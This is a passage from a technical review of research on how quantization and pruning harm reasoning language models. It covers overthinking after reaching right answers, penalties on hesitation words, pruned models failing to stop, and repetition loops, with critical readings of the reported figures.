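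The training target also affects accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the next token of a written trace, while distillation trains it to match the probabilities that its uncompressed version gives to every possible next token. Starting from plainly rounded 3-bit weights, the distilled 1.5B model averaged 53.05 on three mathematics tests after fine-tuning and 55.50 after distillation. For Qwen3-4B, the scores were 61.50 and 73.64.

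Lv and colleagues suggest that full probabilities are a smoother signal than single tokens, but the choice of traces may explain more of the gap between the models. The 1.5B model had originally learned to reason from R1's traces, so fine-tuning on more of them restored its earlier behaviour. Qwen3-4B reasoned differently from R1, and fine-tuning made its reasoning more like R1's. Distillation used the same traces but kept the original Qwen model as the teacher.

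Even then, the student is trained on text it didn't generate, so the training doesn't cover what follows its own mistakes. A quantized model needs that training to stop repeating earlier reasoning. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) proposes on-policy distillation, in which the quantized model generates the text and the teacher corrects it. In *ReQAT*, Lee, Lee and colleagues aim for full accuracy with weights, activations and cache all in 4-bit floating point, by concentrating on the tokens where rounding does the most harm, such as digits and operators.

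### Reinforcement learning with rounded weights

Reinforcement learning can also let a quantized model learn from its own attempts, but it doesn't work if the model is badly damaged to begin with. When Lv and colleagues applied it directly to a 1.5B model quantized to 3 bits by simple rounding, the average score on three mathematics tests rose only from 10.41 to 10.84. After distillation, reinforcement learning raised the average from 55.50 to 56.79 with the rounded weights as the starting point, and from 56.45 to 58.51 with GPTQ weights.

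The paper attributes the failure to a lack of reward. If every attempt at a question is wrong, none scores higher than the others in its group, and the model learns nothing from them. This can't fully explain the failure, because the damaged model still solved 15% of MATH-500, so some groups should have included a correct attempt.

During the successful runs, responses became shorter while accuracy rose, so reinforcement learning may also correct the increase in length caused by quantization. However, Lv and colleagues did not give the uncompressed model the same extra training. That training might have shortened its responses and raised its accuracy too, in which case the gain would not come from repairing quantization damage.

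Quantizing a model while it is first learning to reason seems to be a bad idea. In *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Webb and colleagues found that it impaired learning, and that models did better if the researchers quantized them afterwards or used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in low precision. This is compatible with the gains above, because the model there could already reason and reinforcement learning only refined it. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) notes that most work on quantized reinforcement learning has tried to speed up training, and uses distillation to recover accuracy instead.

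### Models released at 4 bits

Some developers now do this training themselves and publish 4-bit weights as the standard version. Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training after pre-training for *Kimi K2 Thinking*, and claims a "lossless 2x speed-up" in low-latency mode on the model card. The card for the later *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, with weights in the 4-bit MXFP4 format and activations in 8 bits, again with quantization-aware training. NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, says this training began at supervised fine-tuning and continued afterward. The weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, compared with 5.6 at 16 bits.

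OpenAI also released its open gpt-oss reasoning models in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training* recommends adapting them by converting the weights to 16 bits, fine-tuning at that precision, where gradients are more stable, and then using quantization-aware training to return to 4 bits. DeepSeek lists the expert weights of V4 Pro as 4-bit and most of the others as 8-bit, but the storage format alone isn't enough to tell whether training accounted for the rounding.

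Token inflation is harder to check when a company publishes only a model's 4-bit weights. Measuring it requires comparison with the uncompressed model, and converting the 4-bit weights to 16 bits doesn't recover the values from before rounding. Only the developer can then test whether the model would have reached its answers in fewer tokens at full precision.

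## Why quantized models abandon right answers

Quantized models write some of their extra tokens after finding the right answer. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) counted how often the models then failed to give that answer in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer, but They Do Not*. They quantized four of the R1 distillations and QwQ-32B with AWQ, GPTQ and FlatQuant, and ran them at temperature 0.6 on the five benchmarks that Liu and colleagues had used.

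One MATH-500 problem is to find the largest eight-digit number in base 2 and write it in base 10. The uncompressed 1.5B Qwen distillation adds up the powers of two from 128 down to 1, gets 255 and finishes in about 1,100 tokens. With 3-bit AWQ, the model also gets 255 from the same sum. Its output then raises the possibility that "eight-digit" might mean eight decimal digits that are all 0 or 1, and that the phrasing might be a trick. After about 5,500 tokens, it still hasn't given an answer.

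### Sorting the wrong answers

To find out how common this is, Lotfi and colleagues had GPT-5 read each wrong response alongside the correct answer and choose one of four labels:

- overthinking, when the trace reaches the correct answer but the model doesn't give it as the final one
- logical error, when the model follows a wrong plan or misreads the problem from early on
- arithmetic error, when the plan is right but a calculation is wrong
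- other, which covers badly formatted answers, invented conditions and anything else

GPT-5 had to label a failure as overthinking if the trace reached the correct answer at any point and the model didn't commit to it, whatever else had gone wrong. The researchers also labelled some of the failures by hand, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs more than 95% of the time.

These counts are for the 1.5B model on the 500 problems of MATH-500. The last column is all wrong answers minus overthinking errors.

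| Version | Average tokens | Wrong answers | Overthinking | All other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 5,156 | 72 | 19 | 53 |
| W4A4KV4, FlatQuant | 8,041 | 168 | 64 | 104 |
| 3-bit AWQ | 23,444 | 265 | 139 | 126 |

With 3-bit AWQ, overthinking accounts for 52% of failures, up from 26% in the uncompressed model. It accounts for 120 of the 193 additional wrong answers, but other errors also more than doubled and make up the remaining 73. With FlatQuant, other errors make up slightly more than half of the additional wrong answers (51 of 96).

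Lotfi and colleagues write that logical and arithmetic errors stayed roughly flat, which can only be true if nearly all the increase fell under the fourth label. The quantized models also found the right answer less often. The uncompressed model reached it on 447 problems and abandoned it on 19 of those, or 4%. The FlatQuant version reached it on 396 and abandoned 16% of them, and the AWQ version reached it on 374 and abandoned 37%. Even if the AWQ model had kept every right answer it found, it would have scored 75%, below the uncompressed model's actual 86%.

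GPTQ damages this model less. At 3 bits, the model gave 142 wrong answers and its traces averaged 6,813 tokens. Accuracy fell by 14 points, while length grew by only a third. On GSM8K, the 3-bit AWQ version made 197 overthinking errors, about 41% of its failures. The 3-bit GPTQ and FlatQuant versions together made 147, about a quarter of theirs. Overthinking is therefore the most common type of failure only in the most damaged version.

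The labelling rule may also exaggerate the increase. Many MATH-500 answers are small whole numbers, so a model that guesses 3, 5 and 7 will mention the right answer if it is 5. Such lucky mentions are more likely in a trace of 23,000 tokens than in one of 5,000. GPT-5's agreement with human labels is good evidence that it applied the rule properly, but people applying the same rule could also count lucky mentions. Counting only right answers that appear in the first 5,000 tokens of each trace would be a fairer comparison.

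The label also covers two failures: settling on a wrong answer after finding the right one, and running out of tokens before giving any answer. Pruned models also run out of tokens before answering, which the next section covers.

All these counts are for the smallest model. Across the 28 combinations of model and quantization method, those that lost more accuracy generally also wrote longer traces, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But the 8B Llama model with 3-bit AWQ lost 14.5 points on average while its traces grew by only 5%, and the 14B Qwen model with 3-bit GPTQ lost about 5 points and wrote slightly less than before. Larger models can evidently lose accuracy without writing much longer traces, and a similar count is needed to determine how many of their failures are abandoned right answers.

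### Where the two models disagree

To see what sets off the extra thinking, Lotfi and colleagues compared the uncompressed and 3-bit AWQ models token by token. They gave both models the same text up to a given point and compared the probabilities that each assigned to the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

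where *p* holds the uncompressed model's probabilities and *q* the quantized model's. It is zero when the two agree exactly. In this invented example, only two tokens are possible at each position:

| Choice | Uncompressed | Quantized | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7" or "8" | 99% and 1% | 98.4% and 1.6% | 0.0015 |
| "So" or "Wait" | 50% and 50% | 38% and 62% | 0.031 |

On the real traces, divergence between the two models was highest where the quantized model wrote words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", and lowest where it wrote digits, mathematical symbols and formatting. Divergence also tended to be higher where the uncompressed model was less sure of the next token. Its rank correlation with that model's entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, was 0.92.

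Much of that correlation is to be expected, because the same disturbance changes probabilities more when the model is unsure. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. In both rows of the example, quantization raises the second token's logit relative to the first by the same amount, 0.5. The divergence is about 20 times greater in the second row only because the choice there was close. For two tokens with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, a small shift δ in the gap between their logits gives

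$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, p\,(1-p)\, \delta^2,$$

which is largest at *p* = ½, where entropy is also largest. Any disturbance of roughly even size would produce the pattern. Lotfi and colleagues accept this and expect the same from pruning or distillation. Two models of different ability also agree closely on predictable tokens and diverge sharply at a few others, as *LightReasoner* (2025) found without quantizing anything. There, however, the peaks included arithmetic operations, which were among the most stable tokens under quantization.

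Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Precision on Demand*, found the same link between divergence and uncertainty in another model, Qwen3-0.6B. The most likely token differed between 4-bit and 8-bit weights at 3.8% of 36,724 steps in GSM8K solutions. When a step where the token differed was paired with one where it didn't, the step where it differed had the higher entropy 93% of the time.

Hesitation words also make up less of the disagreement than the examples suggest. Lotfi and colleagues list the 50 tokens with the highest average divergence, and only eight are forms of words such as "wait", "but" or "maybe". Most of the others begin a step or a clause, such as "since", "if", "then" and "compute". *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls such uncertain positions forks, because the word chosen there often decides where the reasoning goes next.

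Quantization can cause overthinking only if it pushes the model towards hesitation more often than away from it, which KL divergence doesn't measure. Lotfi and colleagues' explanation for such a push is that hesitation words are already close competitors where the model is uncertain about the next token, so a small disturbance can be enough to select one. At the most uncertain fifth of positions, at least one hesitation word is two to four times as likely to be among the model's top 20 candidates as at the other positions.

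Even if disturbances raised and lowered the chance of another check equally often and by the same amount, they would lengthen traces on average. Suppose that after each check the model starts another with probability *w*. The expected number of further checks is *w*/(1 − *w*), which is 1 when *w* is 50%, 1.65 at 62% and 0.61 at 38%, so the increase adds more checks than the decrease removes. One hesitation also makes another more likely. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, took 100 traces from the uncompressed 1.5B model that didn't contain the word "wait" and inserted it once. Over the next 20 positions, the model became about 100 times as likely to write it again.

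### Small errors in digits

High divergence doesn't necessarily mean serious damage. A model that writes "So" instead of "Wait" may still reach the same answer by another route, but a wrong digit can make every later step wrong. Even the small rise in the example above, from a 1% to a 1.6% chance of a wrong digit, adds up over a long trace.

Lee and colleagues designed ReQAT around these confident tokens because they had found that errors there matter more. In one experiment, they switched between the uncompressed model and its 4-bit version during generation. Using the uncompressed model for confident tokens recovered much of the lost accuracy, while using it for uncertain ones recovered little. But most tokens are confident, so the uncompressed model probably also generated far more of the trace in the first case. A second experiment avoids this problem by adding noise to the logits of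 either the most certain or the least certain quarter of tokens. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell much more when the noise was added to the most certain quarter. However, the noise was proportional to each logit's size, so it may have been stronger for those tokens.

A later paper, *ReSET* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from the distilled 7B Qwen model. After quantization, the correct word "three" was still the most likely next token, but "four" had gained enough probability for the model to pick it occasionally. Lee, Lee and colleagues also found that quantization often makes the model less uncertain at words such as "Alternatively", concentrating its probability on a few tokens. If those tokens are mostly hesitation words, this finding fits Lotfi and colleagues' account better than the idea that quantization simply adds noise to close choices. As a remedy, *ReSET* lowers the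 sampling temperature where the model is confident and raises it where the model is uncertain, which improved AIME scores by up to 2.6 points.

The way a model picks its tokens may explain part of the disagreement. Khan and colleagues always took the most likely token, so a slightly higher chance of "four" would have made no difference unless "four" became the top token. The top token changes mostly where the model is unsure. When Khan and colleagues recomputed the most uncertain 16% of steps with 8-bit weights, accuracy on 150 GSM8K problems rose from 55.3% to 62.7%, close to the full 8-bit model's 64.0%, though with so few problems the gain could be due to chance. Lotfi and colleagues sampled tokens at random, so a wrong token could cause an error by becoming slightly more likely, even if it didn't become the top token. The 73 additional errors outside the overthinking category may include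 many that began with a wrong digit, but nobody has traced them.

### A penalty on hesitation words

If hesitation words cause the overthinking, making them less likely should reduce it. Lotfi and colleagues chose 50 such words by hand, including "wait", "but", "maybe", "however" and "mistake", and subtracted a constant λ from their logits at every step:

$$z'(v) = \begin{cases} z(v) - \lambda & \text{if } v \text{ is on the list,} \\ z(v) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

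In the two-token example, subtracting 0.5 from the logit of "Wait" brings its probability back from 62% to 50%, and subtracting 2 lowers it to 18%. The model can still write the penalized words when their logits are high enough. The repetition and frequency penalties that failed after layer pruning also lower the logits of digits and equals signs, which this penalty doesn't change.

The researchers tried eight values of λ from 0.5 to 4 on six quantized versions of the 1.5B model. Traces became 12 to 23% shorter on average over the five benchmarks, depending on λ, and average accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The 3-bit AWQ version improved the most. On MATH-500, its score rose from 47.0 to 61.2, its average trace shrank from 23,444 tokens to 12,873, and its overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58. With FlatQuant, overthinking errors fell from 64 to 34.

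Other errors rose slightly, from 126 to 136 with AWQ and from 104 to 109 with FlatQuant. The penalty therefore mostly turned abandoned answers into correct ones, but it didn't help the model find answers it had missed. With AWQ, the penalty recovered 14 of the 39 points lost to quantization.

Lotfi and colleagues compared their list with three other lists of 50 tokens each. Penalizing random tokens changed almost nothing. Penalizing the tokens with the lowest divergence made traces up to 41% longer and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 points. Penalizing those with the highest divergence shortened traces when λ was small but lowered accuracy when λ was large.

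The first two comparisons are weaker than they look. The random list contains tokens such as "goalie" and "REUTERS", which a model hardly ever writes in a mathematics solution, so penalizing them would have little effect. The low-divergence list contains the end-of-thinking token, the token that ends the whole response, and the words "Final", "Answer" and "boxed". Penalizing these discourages the model from stopping, which could explain the longer traces even if its mathematics is undamaged. The high-divergence list is a better comparison because it consists mostly of common words, and it too shortened traces at low settings. A list of equally common words that excludes hesitation words would be better still.

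Reversing the penalty gives stronger evidence that hesitation words control trace length. Raising the logits of the 50 words lengthened traces by up to 445% and lowered accuracy by up to 34 points, while raising those of random tokens had almost no effect. So the words can cause long, unsuccessful traces, though this doesn't establish how much of the original damage came from them.

### The uncompressed models improve too

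A penalty that repaired damage from quantization should help quantized models more than uncompressed ones. These are average scores over the five benchmarks, with the best value of λ for each version:

| Model | Uncompressed | With penalty | 3-bit AWQ | With penalty | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.5 | 50.7 | 29.0 | 35.2 | 19.5 | 15.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.5 | 66.7 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 6.2 | 9.2 |
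| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.3 | 62.1 | 46.8 | 47.6 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.7 | 74.1 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0 | 80.7 | 72.9 | 73.7 | 6.1 | 7.0 |

The gap between the uncompressed and quantized models narrowed only for the 1.5B model. The uncompressed 7B model gained 3.2 points and its quantized version gained 0.2, so the penalty widened the gap. With 3-bit GPTQ, the gap narrowed for the Llama model and widened slightly for the other four. Trace lengths show a similar pattern. The penalty shortened QwQ's traces by 9.6% both before and after 3-bit AWQ, while it shortened the 1.5B model's traces by 9% before and 28% after.

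Lotfi and colleagues conclude that quantization worsens a tendency that reasoning models already have. A year earlier, Ding, Chen and colleagues had found it in the uncompressed 1.5B model, whose wrong responses contained twice as many hesitation words as its right ones. Penalizing a similar list of words shortened MATH-500 responses by about 1,000 tokens each, at nearly the same accuracy.

The accuracy gains in the table are probably too high, because Lotfi and colleagues picked each λ by its score on the same benchmarks. If the scores varied only by chance, the best of eight scores would still be about 1.4 standard deviations above their average. That is 2.7 points for the uncompressed 7B model, most of its reported gain. For the 1.5B model with 3-bit AWQ, it is 2.4 points out of 6.2, so that improvement is probably real. Some versions lost accuracy even at their best setting. For example,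 the 7B model with 4-bit GPTQ fell from 65.2 to 63.8.

The researchers describe the penalty as a test of their explanation, not as a method for everyday use. It supports the claim that hesitation words keep models from committing to right answers, but it can't separate the hesitation that quantization adds from what was already there.

### What happens to useful checks

The penalized words also introduce self-verification that works. R1's trace for the perfect-square problem changed direction at "Wait, that seems too simplified". The list also includes "recheck", "wrong", "error" and "incorrect", which a model needs to report a mistake. Lotfi and colleagues did not measure the penalty's effect on successful corrections.

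Whether a check helps depends on how often it corrects a wrong answer and how often it overturns a right one. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 80% of problems, and checking corrects 30% of the wrong answers and overturns 2% of the right ones. Checking gains 6 percentage points of accuracy and loses 1.6. If quantization raises the share of right answers overturned to 10%, the loss grows to 8 points, and the model would be more accurate without checking. But on harder problems, where the first answer is right only 30% of the time, the same unreliable checks gain 21 points and lose 3. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves that, in a simplified reasoning task, checking improves accuracy as long as both kinds of error stay within bounds, even if the checker is weak.

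Experiments on uncompressed models suggest that the danger grows with difficulty. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) banned 17 hesitation words, including "check" and "verify". Three reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, including QwQ-32B, then wrote 13 to 31% less on mathematics contests, and their accuracy changed by about −2 to +6 points. They still checked their work. In one trace, Qwen3-32B discarded an invalid root and then substituted its solution into both original equations.

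The distilled Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters did much worse under the same ban. They lost little on the easiest contest, but more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. The researchers suggest that distilled models depend more on the wording of the traces they learned from. Size could also be the reason, because the Qwen3 model that withstood the ban has 32 billion parameters. Either explanation is a reason for caution about Lotfi and colleagues' approach, since four of their five models are distillations of 14 billion parameters or fewer. Their penalty is milder than a ban, and its effect on AIME was inconsistent. It raised the uncompressed 14B model's score from 57.8 to 63.3 but lowered the 4-bit GPTQ version's from 62.2 to 56.7.

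In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for points in a trace where the model's internal state suddenly became more closely related to the correct answer. The tokens there were often "Wait", "Hmm", "So" and "Therefore". Fully suppressing these tokens seriously lowered accuracy, while suppressing the same number of random tokens hardly mattered. But "So" and "Therefore" introduce conclusions as well as doubts, so the harm may not come from losing the checks. In the *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), banning only "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" did less harm. Accuracy on MMMU, a test of questions about images, fell from 76.0% to 74.1%, and length fell by 18%.

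A more selective penalty would suppress only the checks that add nothing. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) distinguishes checks that only confirm what the model has already established from other checks, and finds that the model is less certain of its wording when it begins a confirming check. A penalty could use that difference, but it would have to work in a quantized model, whose uncertainty has changed.

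Lotfi and colleagues sorted only the traces that ended in failure, so they didn't measure how often later checks corrected a quantized model's wrong intermediate answers. Sorting the successful traces too, with and without the penalty, would show whether a quantized model that hesitates less also corrects itself less.

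## Why pruned models reason on without stopping

Pruned models often run out of tokens while still reasoning, so they never give an answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Reason but Not to Stop* that this failure causes a large part of the accuracy loss from pruning, and that moderate pruning leaves much of a model's reasoning ability intact. They did most of their pruning with OBC, a calibration method that two of them developed.

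They removed 10 to 70% of the individual weights from six models, usually with SparseGPT and sometimes with Wanda. Four were R1 distillations (the 1.5B, 7B and 14B Qwen models and the 8B Llama model), and two were OpenThinker3 models (1.5B and 7B) distilled from QwQ-32B. The tests were the 262 hardest problems in MATH-500, the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and 95 easy and medium problems from LiveCodeBench. The models sampled at temperature 0.6 and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

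### No answer or a wrong answer

Nguyen and colleagues looked at problems that the uncompressed model had solved to separate the two kinds of failure. The table gives the results, in percent, for the pruned 7B Qwen model.

| Sparsity | MATH-500: right | No answer | Wrong | AIME 2025: right | No answer | Wrong | LiveCodeBench: right | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93 | 1 | 5 | 70 | 9 | 21 | 89 | 2 | 9 |
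| 50% | 91.7 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 64 | 18 | 18 | 65 | 11 | 24 |
| 60% | 77.8 | 16.8 | 5.4 | 44 | 28 | 28 | 25 | 48 | 27 |
| 70% | 26 | 67 | 7 | 13 | 73 | 14 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

When sparsity rises from 50% to 60%, nearly all the additional failures on MATH-500 are traces that never end. Wrong answers are no more common at 60% sparsity than at 10%, where pruning does little harm, so most wrong answers probably reflect ordinary variation between attempts.

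The other two tests support the argument less well. At 50% sparsity, the 7B model's wrong programs were twice as common as its missing ones. Between 50% and 60% sparsity, the share of its finished programs that were right fell from 73% to 48%, so failure to stop doesn't explain all the damage to its programming. On AIME, missing and wrong answers were equally common at both sparsities. At 60%, however, missing answers outnumbered wrong ones in 16 of the 18 combinations of the six models and three tests.

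High accuracy among finished answers can also be misleading, because hard problems need longer traces and are more likely to hit the length limit, so the problems a damaged model finishes are increasingly the easy ones.

A second experiment suggests that this happened on AIME. Nguyen and colleagues let the unfinished traces continue to 65,536 tokens. With half its weights removed, the 7B model had left 51 of its 120 traces unfinished. It then finished 36 of them, but only two with the right answer. The 14B model finished 31 of 44, with three right. At 60% sparsity, the two models together finished only 14 of 141 traces, with one right, and at 70% they finished none.

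The researchers conclude that a shortage of tokens isn't the main problem. The results at 50% sparsity suggest that failing to stop isn't the main problem there either, because the models eventually stopped on most of these traces and were nearly always wrong. The uncompressed models did little better, with two right answers out of 35 late finishes. Going from 10% to 50% sparsity raised the number of the 7B model's unfinished traces from 24 to 51 but lowered its right answers only from 38 to 36. Most of the new unfinished traces were therefore probably on problems it would have got wrong anyway.

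### How many endless traces contain the answer

Nguyen and colleagues then searched the endless MATH-500 traces for the right answer. They counted it as present if it appeared in a box or at the end of a sentence with a cue such as "thus" or "we get". On a sample of 250 traces from the 7B model, this rule gave the same result as another language model 96% of the time.

At 60% sparsity, most endless traces never stated the right answer. It appeared in 41.4% of the 7B model's endless traces and 39.2% of the 14B model's. In the 7B traces that contained it, the right answer first appeared a median of 13% of the way through, after about 2,100 tokens. Traces that stated the right answer may also have stated wrong ones, as with the overthinking errors of quantized models, and the model may not have identified which was right.

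Making the model answer is one way to test for recognition. Nguyen and colleagues appended the end-of-thinking token after 8,192 tokens of thinking and prompted the model for its answer. The table compares the results with the score each model would get if every endless trace that stated the right answer counted as correct.

| Model | Sparsity | Uncompressed | Pruned | Counting stated answers | Forced to answer |
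|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60% | 75.2 | 15.5 | 32.6 | 34.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60% | 85.1 | 70.2 | 75.2 | 75.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70% | 85.1 | 21.9 | 43.7 | 43.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60% | 88.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70% | 88.4 | 15.7 | 33.0 | 31.9 |

The last two columns are close in every row. This suggests that a pruned model that has reached the right answer but kept reasoning can usually give that answer when forced to stop. The match may be partly coincidental, because forcing an answer also cuts off some traces that would have ended correctly.

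The table also shows that forcing an answer recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy in the 1.5B and 7B models, and 15 to 22% in the 14B model, so the failure to stop does not explain most of the loss.

The scores in the fifth column may be too low. The 7B model's 5-point gain at 60% sparsity corresponds to about 13 of its 57 endless traces, or 23%, not 41.4%. The paper describes the counting rule in two ways, and the researchers may have used the stricter one here. With the looser rule, the gain would be about 9 points, still less than two-thirds of the loss.

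### The stopping signal

A model that never stops may have lost the ability to recognise when it has finished. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with teacher forcing, which means feeding a model a fixed text and recording the probability it gives to each next token. They fed the uncompressed model's correct traces to the pruned versions and recorded the probability of the end-of-thinking token where the original had written it.

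| Model | Test | 50% sparsity | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 0.980 | 0.727 | 0.035 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2025 | 0.998 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME 2025 | 0.995 | 0.854 | 0.073 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | AIME 2025 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.839 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | MATH-500 | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.578 |

Up to 60% sparsity, the larger models nearly always recognise the point where the original model stopped reasoning. At 70%, the distilled Qwen models mostly don't, although in the 7B and 14B models the stopping token is still billions of times more likely at that point than earlier in the trace. OpenThinker3-7B keeps much of this signal even at 70%, yet it failed to finish 99% of the MATH-500 problems that its uncompressed version had solved. In that model, recognising a good stopping point is clearly a different ability from reaching one.

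The test is easy in one respect, because the uncompressed model has probably summed up its result just before it closes its thinking, which makes stopping the obvious next step. A pruned model that never writes such a summary lacks that cue.

Nguyen and colleagues addressed this in a further experiment by stopping the replay earlier. They cut the uncompressed model's correct traces at a paragraph break soon after the right answer first appeared, and had the pruned models continue from there. On MATH-500, the 7B model failed to finish 2% of these continuations at 50% sparsity, 15% at 60% and 65% at 70%. When it wrote the whole trace itself, on problems that the uncompressed model had solved, it failed to finish 3.8%, 16.8% and 67%. The two sets of problems aren't identical, but receiving a correct solution seems to have helped this model very little with stopping.

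This is the best evidence that pruning damages a model's ability to stop separately from its ability to solve problems. The supplied solutions helped the 14B model more. At 60% sparsity, it failed to finish 8% of the continuations, compared with 16% of its own traces.

### Repeating instead of moving on

Nguyen and colleagues next asked whether pruning makes a model favour repetition. They took points in the uncompressed model's traces where a paragraph began with a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively", and compared two possible next paragraphs. One repeated the preceding paragraph, and the other was the paragraph with new content that the uncompressed model had actually written. The measure is the difference in log-probability over the first 32 tokens,

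$$\Delta = \log p(\text{repeat}) - \log p(\text{progress}).$$

On AIME, the 7B model's average difference rose from −15.3 before pruning to −11.9 at 50% sparsity, −9.6 at 60% and −5.0 at 70%. A difference of −15.3 corresponds to odds of about 4 million to one in favour of the new paragraph, and −5.0 to about 150 to one. On average, pruned models still favoured the new paragraph, but by much less, except for the 1.5B model at 70% sparsity, which favoured the repeat.

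The design of the test may explain part of the shift. The uncompressed model wrote the new paragraph, so any damage to the model makes that paragraph harder to predict, while copying the previous paragraph stays easy. The shift was about as large at randomly chosen paragraphs as at those beginning with "wait", so it has little to do with hesitation words.

To see what models do when they write freely, the researchers labelled each paragraph of the continuations described above. A paragraph counted as a repeat if it overlapped heavily with an earlier one: among all the eight-word sequences in the two paragraphs, at least half had to occur in both. They then calculated how often a repeat followed new content (loop entry) and how often it followed another repeat (loop persistence). These are the probabilities for the 7B model:

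| Sparsity | AIME: entry | Persistence | MATH-500: entry | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.157 |
| 50% | 0.043 | 0.283 | 0.047 | 0.257 |
| 60% | 0.064 | 0.327 | 0.086 | 0.325 |
| 70% | 0.085 | 0.307 | 0.105 | 0.307 |

The tenfold rise in persistence on AIME, from 0.029 to 0.307, is uncertain because the uncompressed model rarely repeated itself there. Of its roughly 1,300 pairs of neighbouring paragraphs, only about 34 began with a repeat, so a persistence of 0.029 means that one repeat followed another exactly once. On MATH-500, which has more data, persistence only doubled. The rise in loop entry is better supported because it is three- to fourfold on both tests.

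A persistence of 0.307 doesn't describe an endless loop either. If every trace had this persistence, a run of repeats would last 1/(1 − 0.307) = 1.4 paragraphs on average, and repeats would make up about 11% of the text. But 0.307 is an average, so a few traces may repeat endlessly while many others hardly repeat at all. Endless traces may also restate the same ideas in new words, which a count of shared word sequences misses.

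### Why models loop without pruning

These models often loop even before pruning. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes unpruned R1 distillations that sometimes fall into a loop and never write the end-of-thinking token. Pipis and colleagues found that at temperature 0, the distilled Qwen models looped on 76% of AIME attempts at 1.5B, 49% at 7B and 37% at 32B. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 30%, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, whose traces it was trained on. A perfect copy of QwQ would loop no more than QwQ does, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in what the smaller model learned.

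They tested this on a contest problem where OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how to put two letters in alphabetical order. They cut the trace where the final loop began and had OpenThinker3-1.5B and QwQ each continue it five times. The small model looped every time, while QwQ never did. When they sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7, 34 of QwQ's contained an idea needed for the solution, compared with one of the small model's.

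One mechanism, described earlier, is that a model can't identify the correct next step and falls back on an easy restatement. Pipis and colleagues demonstrated it by training small transformers to walk through a network. The walk leads from the start to a junction with five branches, only one of which leads to the goal, and the model can always return to the start instead. Finding the right branch is hard to learn, but returning is easy. When the model always took its most likely action, it mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction, and reached the goal in only 5.5% of walks, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random.

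The second mechanism doesn't require a hard step. In another version, the training walks took branches at random until one reached the goal. The model learned nearly equal probabilities for the branches, but with small biases that persisted through a walk. The most probable branch was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. The second most probable was the same on 60%, even though the model never took that branch, so the persistence can't come only from the model copying its earlier choices. The model reached the goal in 44% of walks when it always took the most probable branch, and in about 99% with random sampling.

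In a trace, this looks like a model starting again after a contradiction and making the same mistake. For example, on a problem about numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly left the last digit out of a sum.

Once a loop starts, it reinforces itself. In the network task, adding one looping walk per thousand to the training data was enough to make the probability of returning rise towards 1 as a loop continued. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar effect in full-sized reasoning models, where text the model has already written serves as a premise for writing it again.

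Pruning could plausibly strengthen all of this by adding errors to what the model had learned, which would fit the shift towards repetition that Nguyen and colleagues measured. It would also explain why models loop both before and after finding an answer. Loops after the answer occur without pruning too. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems than on hard ones, often because they found the answer and then endlessly repeated that they would now present it.

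### Steering towards an ending

Nguyen and colleagues tried to correct the failure without changing any weights. They used the pruned models' continuations of correct traces, and separated those that ended from those that ran to the token limit. Both kinds start from the same text, so a consistent difference between their internal states should relate to stopping and not to the problem. For each starting point *b*, the researchers averaged the hidden states (the vectors passed between layers) over each group and took the difference of means:

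$$r = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} \left( \mu_b^{\text{ended}} - \mu_b^{\text{endless}} \right).$$

They stopped averaging at the position where the uncompressed model had finished thinking, which leaves out the long loops that follow. While the model generates text, they add this direction to the hidden state *h* of one layer at every token,

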